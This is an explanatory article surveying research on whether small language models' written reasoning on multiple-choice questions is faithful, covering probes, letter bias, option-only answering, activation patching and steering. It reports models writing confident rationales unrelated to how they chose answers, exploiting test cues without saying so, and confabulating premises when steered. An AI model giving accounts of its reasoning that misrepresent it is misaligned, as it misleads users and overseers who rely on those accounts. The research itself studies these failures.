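# Confident but Unjustified Reasoning in Small Language Models on Multiple-Choice Questions, and How to Measure Its Faithfulness

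## What it means for a written reason to be faithful

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. It can answer a multiple-choice question with just a letter (a *direct answer*), or it can write out some reasoning first and then give the letter. That reasoning usually reads well and sounds confident, but it may be wrong, and even correct reasoning may have little to do with how the model chose its answer. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* when it reflects what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is hard to measure, and the results for small models, which can run on a phone or a laptop, are disputed.

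Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, give an example of a model whose written reasoning does not support its answer. The question asks which of four things is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction: (a) stridor, a harsh sound from a narrowed airway, (b) bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, (c) severe wheeze, or (d) rash. The right answer is b, because anaphylaxis normally makes the heart race. The model first writes that anaphylaxis can cause difficulty breathing, a rapid heartbeat and a rash. It then accepts all four options as symptoms, including bradycardia, on the grounds that "anaphylaxis can cause a rapid heartbeat to slow down". By this reasoning, the question has no correct answer, but the model then writes "However" and gives b as the correct answer.

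A grader who looks only at the letter would give this answer full marks, but the stated reasons do not support b and, if anything, rule it out. The model's confidence would also be a poor warning, since Fu and colleagues found that models in general become more confident when they reason first, whether or not the answer is right. The early remark about a rapid heartbeat may have led the model to b, and the sentence on bradycardia may have been a slip with no effect. Or something in the question may have already led the model to b, so that it would have chosen b whatever it wrote. Both explanations fit the text, so rereading it can't show which is correct.

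### From question to letter

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024):

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y; x))}{\sum_{z} \exp(L(z; x))}$$

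Here x is the text so far, L(y; x) is the logit of a candidate token y, and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary.

Multiple-choice tests use these probabilities directly. The anaphylaxis question comes from MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions on 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected from practice exams and similar material. Their prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, may include up to five solved examples, then gives the question and its options and ends with "Answer:". The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and take the most probable letter as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) does nearly the same with three small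 models, applying softmax to the logits of the four letters at the end of the prompt.

Suppose the logits for A to D are 2, 4, 1 and 1. Softmax over those four gives A about 11 percent, B 81 percent, and C and D 4 percent each, so the model's confidence in B is about 81 percent. This figure leaves out the probability the model gives to tokens that aren't option letters, such as a space or "The". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore distinguishes the plain probability of a letter from its share of the probability given to all the option letters. If B gets 45 percent of the total, the other letters get 15 percent between them and other tokens get the remaining 40 percent, then the model's confidence in B is 45 percent by the first measure and 75 percent by the second.

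This method needs adjusting when the model reasons before answering, because its first token will then probably begin a sentence. Researchers have to read the letter's probability at the end of the response instead. Fu and colleagues used one prompt that told the model to respond with only the letter, and another that told it to think step by step, in at least three steps, and finish with the letter. They then located the chosen letter in each response and took the probability the model had given it.

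### Reasons before the answer and after it

A *rationale* is any written justification of an answer, whether it comes before or after the answer. A *trace*, or chain of thought, is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Because a model bases each new token only on the tokens before it, a trace can change which letter the model gives, but an explanation written after the letter can't. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise separates chain-of-thought reasoning, which precedes the model's prediction, from free-text explanations of a prediction.

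Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer does not determine whether it is faithful. A person who explains a decision the next day may well report it accurately, and in principle a model could too. A trace written before the answer could have changed it, but may not have. If the model had in effect settled on b before it wrote about stridor, the trace is an after-the-fact explanation that appears before the answer. Researchers call this *post-hoc reasoning*.

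### Which models count as small

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. By convention, a *small* model has up to about 10 billion of them, though definitions vary. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) sets the range at 1 to 12 billion and includes a few models at about 20 billion. Apple's later AFM 3 Core, which runs on the user's own device, has 3 billion parameters and is small by any of these definitions. AFM 3 Core Advanced is harder to classify because it also runs on the device but has 20 billion parameters, of which it activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

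People use small models mostly because they are cheap. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper in their favour, says that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Small models also need only a few hours of computing to adapt to a new task, and they work offline, so private data can stay where it is. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public site for sharing models, reports that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters. That figure needs some care because far more small models than large ones are available to download, automated systems inflate the counts, and many models of that size are used for search or tagging rather than answering exam questions.

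The question of what drives a small model's answers is also fairly new, because early small models could barely answer at all. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran their test in 2020, the versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored around 25 percent, the same as guessing among four options. By 2025, some 7-billion-parameter models matched models of up to 70 billion parameters on language understanding. A model is much easier to believe when it gets most questions right and writes a tidy paragraph for each.

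### Four ways for a rationale to be good

Calling an explanation "good" conflates several different properties. A simple example is the question 7 × 8, with the options (a) 54, (b) 56, (c) 63 and (d) 64.

A rationale is *sound* if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. "Seven sevens are 49, and another 7 makes 56, so b" is sound no matter who or what wrote it.

A rationale is *plausible* if a human reader finds it convincing. "Eight eights are 64, and taking away one 8 leaves 54, so a" might convince a reader in a hurry, but it isn't sound because the subtraction is wrong.

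A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54" and picks option (a) because of that line, the rationale is faithful even though the arithmetic and the answer are wrong.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. Of a hundred answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, about eighty should be correct. You can't judge this from one question. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

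Suppose a model is given five solved examples in which the answer is always b, and is then asked for 7 × 8. It picks b because of the pattern, but writes the sound rationale above about seven sevens. Every step is true, but none of them is why the model chose b. The same words would be faithful if the model had chosen b by doing the calculation. Faithfulness is therefore a relation between the text and the model that produced it, so reading the text alone can't establish it.

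*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recounts a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combines features for a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) with others that do addition. When a user asks how it got the answer, it describes the standard school method of carrying the one. The explanation is sound and most readers would accept it, but it doesn't describe what the model did.

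Conversely, a wrong trace may be faithful, as in another example from Fu and colleagues. The model has to say which of two actions are clearly morally wrong: telling a two-year-old to get out and never come back, and spending the grocery money on weed. It judges the first acceptable and the second wrong, and picks the matching option. The answer is incorrect, but it follows from the steps. The bad judgement about the toddler could plausibly have produced the wrong answer, though coherence alone doesn't prove that it did.

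Sometimes the text itself shows that the model didn't use a step it wrote. In another case from Barez and colleagues, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the hypotenuse is 16, but a few lines later it uses the correct value, 13, in the sum without mentioning the change. Using 16 would have given 33 cm instead of 30, so the 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written step. The anaphylaxis trace looks similar, except that its earlier line about a rapid heartbeat could have led the model to b.

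Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, requiring that a trace also be procedurally correct. A trace with a mistaken step is therefore unfaithful even if the model actually followed that step. This definition makes sense for deciding whether a doctor or a judge should trust the output, but it makes it harder to find out why a model went wrong, because it gives the same label to mistaken reasoning the model used and to stated reasoning it didn't use.

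### Why faithfulness stays out of sight

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that accurately describes how the model reasoned its way to a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's main worry was that researchers kept confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

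They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. A person would already have to understand the model's workings to tell whether an explanation matched them, and so wouldn't need the explanation. Readers' ratings measure plausibility instead. The answer key can't measure faithfulness either, because a wrong answer needs explaining as much as a right one.

*SIFT* (2026) formally defines a variable that equals 1 if the computation described in the trace causally produced the answer, and 0 if the answer came from features that the trace omits or from some other computation. Researchers cannot observe this variable, so they approximate it, either by planting a decisive cue and checking whether the model mentions it, or by having experts audit the traces. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, the audit is the weaker option. An expert can notice that four symptoms leave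 no possible answer, but this shows that the reasoning is unsound, not whether it is faithful. With a planted cue, the researcher knows what changed the answer, though only for questions that contain a cue.

Other tests alter the reasoning. Barez and colleagues suggest that an assertion is irrelevant if you can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer. In the anaphylaxis trace, you would change the line on bradycardia to say that it is *not* a symptom. If the model still answers b, the original line was irrelevant to its answer.

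It may also be unrealistic to expect a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simplifies the process it explains, so a determined critic can always find an input where the two differ. They prefer to measure how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or group of inputs. This seems right for exam questions, where a model might use its trace for arithmetic but ignore it when recalling a date.

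### Activations, probes and AUC

Researchers can also look at the model's computation. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers that represents a token into a new list. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A small model typically has a few dozen layers, with a few thousand numbers per token in each. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between how information moves through these activations and how it gradually appears in the visible reasoning. However, the activations have no labels to show what they represent, such as the model leaning towards answer b.

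A *probe* is a way of finding such a label. Say researchers want to know whether a model has settled on b before it starts its trace. They record the activations at the last token of the prompt for a thousand questions, let the model finish, and note which questions ended in b. Then they fit a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations, to score those questions higher than the rest. Finally, they test it on questions they didn't use to fit it. If it predicts well, information about the final answer was present before the model wrote its first word. That doesn't show that the model *used* the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

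The usual score for a probe is the *AUC*, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that ended in b than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For instance, if three questions that ended in b score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the probe orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of about 0.89. A useless probe can still have high accuracy. If only a quarter of the questions end in b, a probe that gives every question the same low score always predicts "not b" and is right 75 percent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

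## How a model picks an option and attaches a letter to it

To answer with a letter, a model has to find the best option and then produce its letter. If the options are (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown, a model that has worked out that an object is white still has to connect white with A. It can get the question wrong by failing at either task.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used probes to find out when two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, pick an option and when they attach a letter to it. They tested the models on 100 colour-copying questions and 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy, all with four options. In the colour-copying questions, the prompt states that an object is white and then asks what colour it is, so the model only has to copy the word and find its letter.

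The colour task comes from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which had already traced the choice of letter to a few of the model's components. That work concentrated on the last token of the prompt, but a model might make its choice well before then.

### The option comes first and the letter later

At the line break after an option, a model has read the question and that option but none of the later ones. Wong and colleagues recorded the activations at each of these line breaks and trained a probe to predict whether the model would choose the option it had just read. The probe did poorly in the early layers and much better from the middle layers onwards.

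Wong and colleagues then applied the ARC-Easy probe to the colour questions without retraining it. From layer 12 of Llama and layer 20 of Qwen, it ranked the right colour above the other three every time. A probe that had only learned science vocabulary couldn't have done this, so the models seem to have a fairly general signal that an option fits. The researchers treat the correct option and the model's choice as the same, which is reasonable for easy questions but leaves open what the signal looks like when a model is wrong.

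Another probe could identify the overall winner among the four options in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of the closing cue, "Answer: (", it could do so only in the late layers.

A probe that predicts "A" might be detecting either the letter A or the first option in the list, because an ordinary prompt always labels the first option A. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters and leaving the texts in place, as in (C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown. The right option, white, is still first, but its letter is now C.

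At the end of the list, the same probes could still predict the position of the winning option from the middle layers, but they could not predict its new letter from any layer. At the closing cue, they predicted the new letter almost perfectly from the late layers but could no longer predict the position. This suggests that the model first represents the winning option by its position, as something like "the first option", and converts that to a letter such as "C" only when it is about to answer.

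### Copying the signals from one prompt to another

To test whether the models used the information that the probes had found, Wong and colleagues turned to *activation patching*, which means copying some activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer follows. Say white is option A in the original prompt and option B in a changed one. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}$$

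where ℓ is the logit of A, the right letter in the original prompt. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference for A. Wong and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it has nothing to do with whether a written rationale is faithful.

Patching the winner signal at the end of the list had almost no effect, but patching it at the opening bracket, the last token before the letter, pushed the score above 1. So the winner that a probe can read at the end of the list does not by itself determine the letter.

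The scores of the individual options had more influence. Wong and colleagues gave options A and B in the changed prompt the scores that A and B had in the original, which moved the high score from white to grey. The patching score was 0.75 to 0.87 for Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 for Qwen, depending on whether they had swapped the texts or the letters. When they instead matched the options by text, giving white the score it had in the original prompt, the patching score was close to zero or negative. You would expect this if white scored highly in both prompts, since the patch would then change very little.

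There is therefore good evidence that the option appears before the letter, and that the option scores affect the letter. It is less clear how the model gets from the option to the letter. The experiments also cover only two models and one prompt format, in which the model answers immediately. Wong and colleagues warn that models may work differently when they write out their reasoning.

### Favourite letters

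Factors unrelated to the question's subject can influence either step. The simplest is *letter bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or position, regardless of its content.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off: (A) heat, (B) light, (C) solar or (D) electrical. The model correctly answered A. But when the researchers moved heat to B, C and D in turn, the model still answered A, which now meant electrical, solar or light. Heat received 44, 44 and 32 percent of the probability in those three versions, and A received the rest. The model evidently gave some weight to heat as the right answer, but it gave more to the letter A.

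*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures letter bias over a whole test by running about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. It reports the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst letter, which would be near zero for a model without letter bias. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

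| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, has by far the worst position bias. With five solved examples in the prompt, it lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues note that solved examples can add their own bias if their answers aren't spread evenly over the letters. They conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the trend is uneven. For direct answers, Qwen3-8B has a smaller gap than Qwen3-235B, which has about thirty times as many parameters.

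Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 15.3 points to 5.1 and helped most of the other models too, but Qwen3-1.7B still had gaps of about 20 points in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The gap could not have shrunk unless the extra writing changed some answers, so at least some of the traces had an effect. This doesn't show whether the *reasons* in the traces caused the changes.

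The effect of letter bias on a test score depends on where the test puts its right answers. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) moved the right answers on MMLU to the positions that Claude 3 Haiku, a larger model, favoured least, and its accuracy fell from 67 to 53 percent. They propose measuring such preferences with prompts that have no content, so that only the model's preferences can affect its choice.

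It is also unclear whether models favor the letter itself or its place in the list. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced A to D with Cyrillic letters and then with digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another larger model, picked the first option 9 or 10 percent of the time with all three sets of labels, so its bias against that option came from position. It picked the last option 31 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the labels.

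### Unstable answers and lopsided ones

A single score for letter bias can hide two different problems. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models, about two-thirds of them small, on 12 sets of questions. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. From the answers they computed two quantities:

- The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The radiator question counts as a flip, because the model kept the letter but changed the option.
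- The *positional skew* is how unevenly the answers to those unstable questions fall on the letters, measured as a standard deviation.

Multiplying them gives the unevenness of all the model's answers:

$$\operatorname{std}(f) = \text{flip rate} \times \operatorname{std}(g)$$

Here f is each letter's share of all answers, and g is its share of the answers to questions that flip. The formula is exact because stable questions add equally to each letter's count. If a model picks "heat" in all four rotations, it answers A, B, C and D once each.

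For example, suppose one model flips on 40 percent of questions and, on those, picks A 40 percent of the time and each other letter 20 percent. Another model flips on only 10 percent of questions but, on those, picks A 85 percent of the time and each other letter 5 percent. Both answer A 31 percent of the time overall, and both have an overall unevenness of about 0.035, even though the first model flips four times as often and leans much more weakly towards A when it does.

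The two common corrections address different parts of this problem. *Prior correction* uses a small sample of questions to estimate how much a model favours each letter, then divides each letter's probability by that estimate. One version, PriDe, cut the skew by about a third on average but left the flip rate almost unchanged. The other method asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips and some of the skew. It can't remove all of the skew because reversing the list only swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D cancels out, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains.

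The methods look similar on accuracy alone. The average difference between the best and worst letter fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe, 8.2 with reversal, and 5.3 with both. But a stable answer can still be wrong. Reversal raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions on which the model stuck to the same wrong option by 6.2 points.

Flips seem to come largely from uncertainty. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its leading options and also prefers certain positions. Ok and colleagues' results fit this. Less accurate models flipped more, and the probability gap between a model's top two options separated unstable questions from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85.

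Neither study shows where in the model letter bias enters, because Wong and colleagues didn't test for it and Ok and colleagues worked only with output probabilities. It may enter in the late step, where a fixed preference for A could decide the answer when two options are close.

### Answering without the question

Models can also choose an option for its content without using the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example where the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only these options might use a shallow trick and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might use some knowledge of the subject to notice that the other three don't degrade and guess that the missing question is about recycling, which would also lead it to pick the soda can.

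*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on three multiple-choice datasets, showing them the answer options but not the questions. One of the models, Phi-2, has just 2.7 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common correct letter.

The researchers then looked for an explanation. They first tested whether the models had memorised the answers, using prompts such as one that showed the question with the correct text under all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. The models scored at about the baseline. Next, the researchers showed each option alone and asked whether it was correct. On two of the three sets, the models scored lower than when they saw the options together, so they were probably comparing them. Finally,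 the researchers asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the options directly, although the two methods agreed only moderately on which option to pick.

Later work found more clues in the options than these prompts had revealed. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39 percent accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so guessing gives 10 percent. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, it reached 83 percent.

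These figures show what a small model can learn to exploit, which may be more than it normally exploits. Without the extra training, the same model scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see the question.

Letter bias can also pass for this skill. Ovcharov tested models on exam questions for Ukrainian judges, after removing those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent on the remaining 8,128, apparently beating chance. But it answered A 92 percent of the time, and A was right on 29 percent of the questions. The score that such a habit earns by itself is

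$$\text{habit} = \sum_j p_j k_j$$

where p is the share of the model's answers that go to letter j, and k is the share of questions for which j is right. For this model, the habit alone is worth 28.7 percent, so it got almost nothing from reading the options. GPT-5.6, by contrast, scored 51.5 percent against a habit of 25.0.

Ministral 8B, another small model, also scored no better on these questions than it would have by following its habit alone. But on a sample of the questions that Ovcharov had removed, it got 54 percent right when shown only the options. Small models can evidently use clues in the options when the clues are strong enough. The format of the options matters too. Ovcharov found no such effect on a law exam with options such as "i and iii", because these mean nothing without the question.

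Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer and generally larger models only the answer options and read 180 of the reasoning traces. In some traces, the model used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed at the missing question. On school science questions, those guesses matched the real question 83 percent of the time when the answer was correct and 9 percent when it was wrong.

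If the traces are faithful, this makes answering correctly without the question look less like cheating. Balepur and colleagues ran some checks of faithfulness. In one, GPT-5 predicted a model's answer from its trace more than 90 percent of the time. This shows that the traces agree with the answers, but not that the traces produced them, and the researchers treat the traces only as soft evidence.

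### Cues that a trace would leave out

A direct answer may therefore depend on an option's position, how it compares with its neighbours, or how the examiner worded the wrong options. Seeing the options seems to affect answers even when a model reasons. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared ways of presenting questions to 27 models, including Qwen-2.5 7B. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance elsewhere only if the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options.

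An ordinary explanation wouldn't mention any of these cues, because worked solutions to exam questions discuss the subject and a model that imitates them will do the same. In the anaphylaxis question, stridor, wheeze and rash are typical of an allergic reaction, so a model could choose bradycardia simply because it stands out, and its explanation would still be about heart rate. The traces that Balepur and colleagues read sometimes mentioned shallow cues, but the researchers had hidden the question and told the models to use any strategy necessary. A normal exam prompt gives a model no such reason to mention them.

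## How an early choice shapes the reasoning written after it

Wong and colleagues probed models that gave a letter immediately. When a model writes a trace first, it may write a few hundred words between first leaning towards an option and giving its final letter. The trace might change that early preference or only argue for it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to find out which happens in small models. They predicted each answer from the model's activations before the trace began, then altered those activations.

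They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. All five are *instruction-tuned*, meaning that their developers trained them to follow requests. They are not *reasoning models*, which get further training to write long traces before they answer. The models answered four kinds of question, each with two options:

- *Anachronisms*: does a sentence mix up its periods, like one in which a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima?
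- *Logical deduction*: given some facts about the order of three books on a shelf, is the black book the leftmost?
- *Sports*: is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" a plausible sentence?
- *Social judgement*: is some action, such as keeping things clean, appropriate?

### Predicting the answer before the trace

Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers randomly assigned "yes" and "no" to options A and B, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a bias toward one letter. They recorded the activations at the final colon, the last token before the reasoning trace, and the model's final answer.

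Their probe is a *difference of means*. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for the questions it answered no, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The result, w, is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes". To score a new question with activations x, they measured how closely x points the same way:

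$$s = \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

Suppose a token had only two activations, with an average of (3, 1) for yes and (1, 1) for no. Then w is (2, 0). A new question with activations (4, 3) scores 0.8, and one with (1, 3) scores about 0.32. The probe therefore ranks the first question as more likely to be a yes.

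The researchers fitted the probe on 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. To check whether the answers depended on the traces, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis and asked for the answer at once. Separately, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the trace so that it supported the opposite answer. Both checks used 50 questions per model and task that the model had answered correctly. The table averages the accuracy gain over the five models and gives the range across models for everything else.

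| Task | Accuracy gained by writing a trace | AUC of the best probe | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social judgement | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

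The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 pairs of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 pairs. Both exceptions were on sports, where it changed 52 percent of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32 percent of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. So for most of these questions, a simple sum over the activations at one colon could predict the model's answer, and the model would usually have given the same answer without reasoning.

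The probes did worst on logical deduction, which is also the task where traces helped most on average. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers while writing. Their conclusion makes sense, but the results for individual models don't fit it very well. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points on logical deduction from writing a trace, the most of any model, yet its probe was the best of the five. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its probe was the worst.

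Gemma 2 2B kept 98 percent of its logical deduction answers when the trace was removed, so those answers hardly depended on the trace, but the probe still predicted them poorly. The probe may have missed a signal that isn't a simple direction, or the model may have worked out the answer only when it wrote the letter, since it could still use the question at that point. A trace is post-hoc only if the model settled on its answer before writing the trace, and an answer that doesn't depend on the trace isn't enough to show that.

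A model can still change an answer that was predictable before its reasoning trace. On anachronism questions, the probes predicted answers almost perfectly, but a doctored trace still changed more than half of the answers. Cox and colleagues interpret this as the model forming an answer before the trace but being able to abandon it when the trace supports a different one.

### How soon forced answers settle

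A probe at the colon measures only one moment. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole trace in reasoning models including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They cut the trace after each sentence, added an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and recorded the most probable option, called the *forced answer*. The result is a series such as C, C, B, C, D, D, D, where the model would have answered C at first, switched briefly to B, returned to C, and then stayed with D.

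The test used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, each cut down to four options. The forced answer never changed on 58.6 percent of questions for Qwen3-4B and 50.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. Ignoring brief changes raises those figures to 67.0 and 59.2 percent. After the last change, Qwen3-4B wrote another 555 tokens on average, about 36 percent of its trace. Larger models also keep writing after they have settled on an answer, which some researchers call performative reasoning.

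How often the forced answer changes depends heavily on the task. For both models, it stayed the same throughout on only about 20 percent of mathematics problems with a numeric answer, but on more than 97 percent of questions that required choosing a software tool. The overall figure for Qwen3-4B, whose answers change on only 32 percent of queries, pools all of these tasks.

The title claims somewhat more than the experiment shows. On multiple-choice questions, the trace changed the leading option at least briefly in four or five cases out of ten. The method also records only which option leads, so a model whose confidence in C rises from 40 to 95 percent counts as never having changed, though its reasoning may have usefully checked the answer. A forced answer is the one the model gives when interrupted, so it could be a first guess that the model would readily have dropped.

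Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also looked for the same gap using internal measurements. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, internal signs that the model had committed to an answer matched when the answer appeared in the text on only 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches, the model had already committed but kept reasoning.

### Pushing the model towards the other answer

An answer can be predictable before the reasoning is written even when the reasoning is honest. A good student knows at a glance that 7 × 8 is 56, but can still work it out on paper and accept whatever result that gives. The student's answer is predictable because the question is easy. To test whether the early signal influenced the answer, the researchers therefore still had to change the signal and see whether the answer changed with it.

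Changing a signal that a probe can read doesn't always have the intended effect. *ChainSearch* (2026) used an arithmetic task in which a model can backtrack while searching for a solution. Probes could detect whether the reasoning was correct, but pushing the activations in the "correct" direction brought no consistent improvement. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried 29 such interventions on Llama-3.1-8B without correcting its errors. Both papers tried to make a model right more often, which is harder than making it change its answer.

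Cox and colleagues changed the signal by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. At every token after the prompt, they computed

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha \mathbf{w}$$

where x is the activations at token t, w is the probe's direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. In the two-number example, α = −2 turns (4, 3) into (0, 3), and the probe's score falls from 0.8 to 0. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, pushed towards the wrong answer, and raised the strength in steps from 0 to 20 until the output stopped making sense.

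Steering changed more than half of the answers, but that figure is weak evidence by itself, because a model disturbed so badly that it can only guess will get half of two-option questions wrong. As a control, the researchers pushed just as hard in a random direction at right angles to w, drawing a new direction for each question. The random pushes also changed answers, levelling off at around half, but steering along w changed more in every case.

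The gap between the probe directions and the random pushes was clearest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the two largest models. The probe directions worked about equally well in all five models, but the random pushes changed many answers only in the smaller three. The evidence for a specific early answer signal is therefore weakest in the smallest models, where almost any strong disturbance has a large effect.

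### Invented premises and non-sequiturs

A steered model still writes a reasoning trace, which has to end at an answer the model would not normally have given. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises.

In some traces, the wrong answer followed logically from false premises, which the researchers call *confabulation*. A steered model calls the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player when asked whether it is plausible that he shot a free throw. In a logical deduction example, the question states that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B writes that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and concludes that Ada could have come first. A reader who checked only whether the steps led to the answer would accept both traces.

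Other traces had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them, an error called *non-entailment*. In one example, the prompt stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked Gemma 2 2B whether they were. The model wrote that limes were the cheapest and papayas cost more, then concluded, "So, the best answer is: (B) No". In the anaphylaxis trace, the final letter similarly doesn't follow from the reasoning before it, though nobody steered the model in that case.

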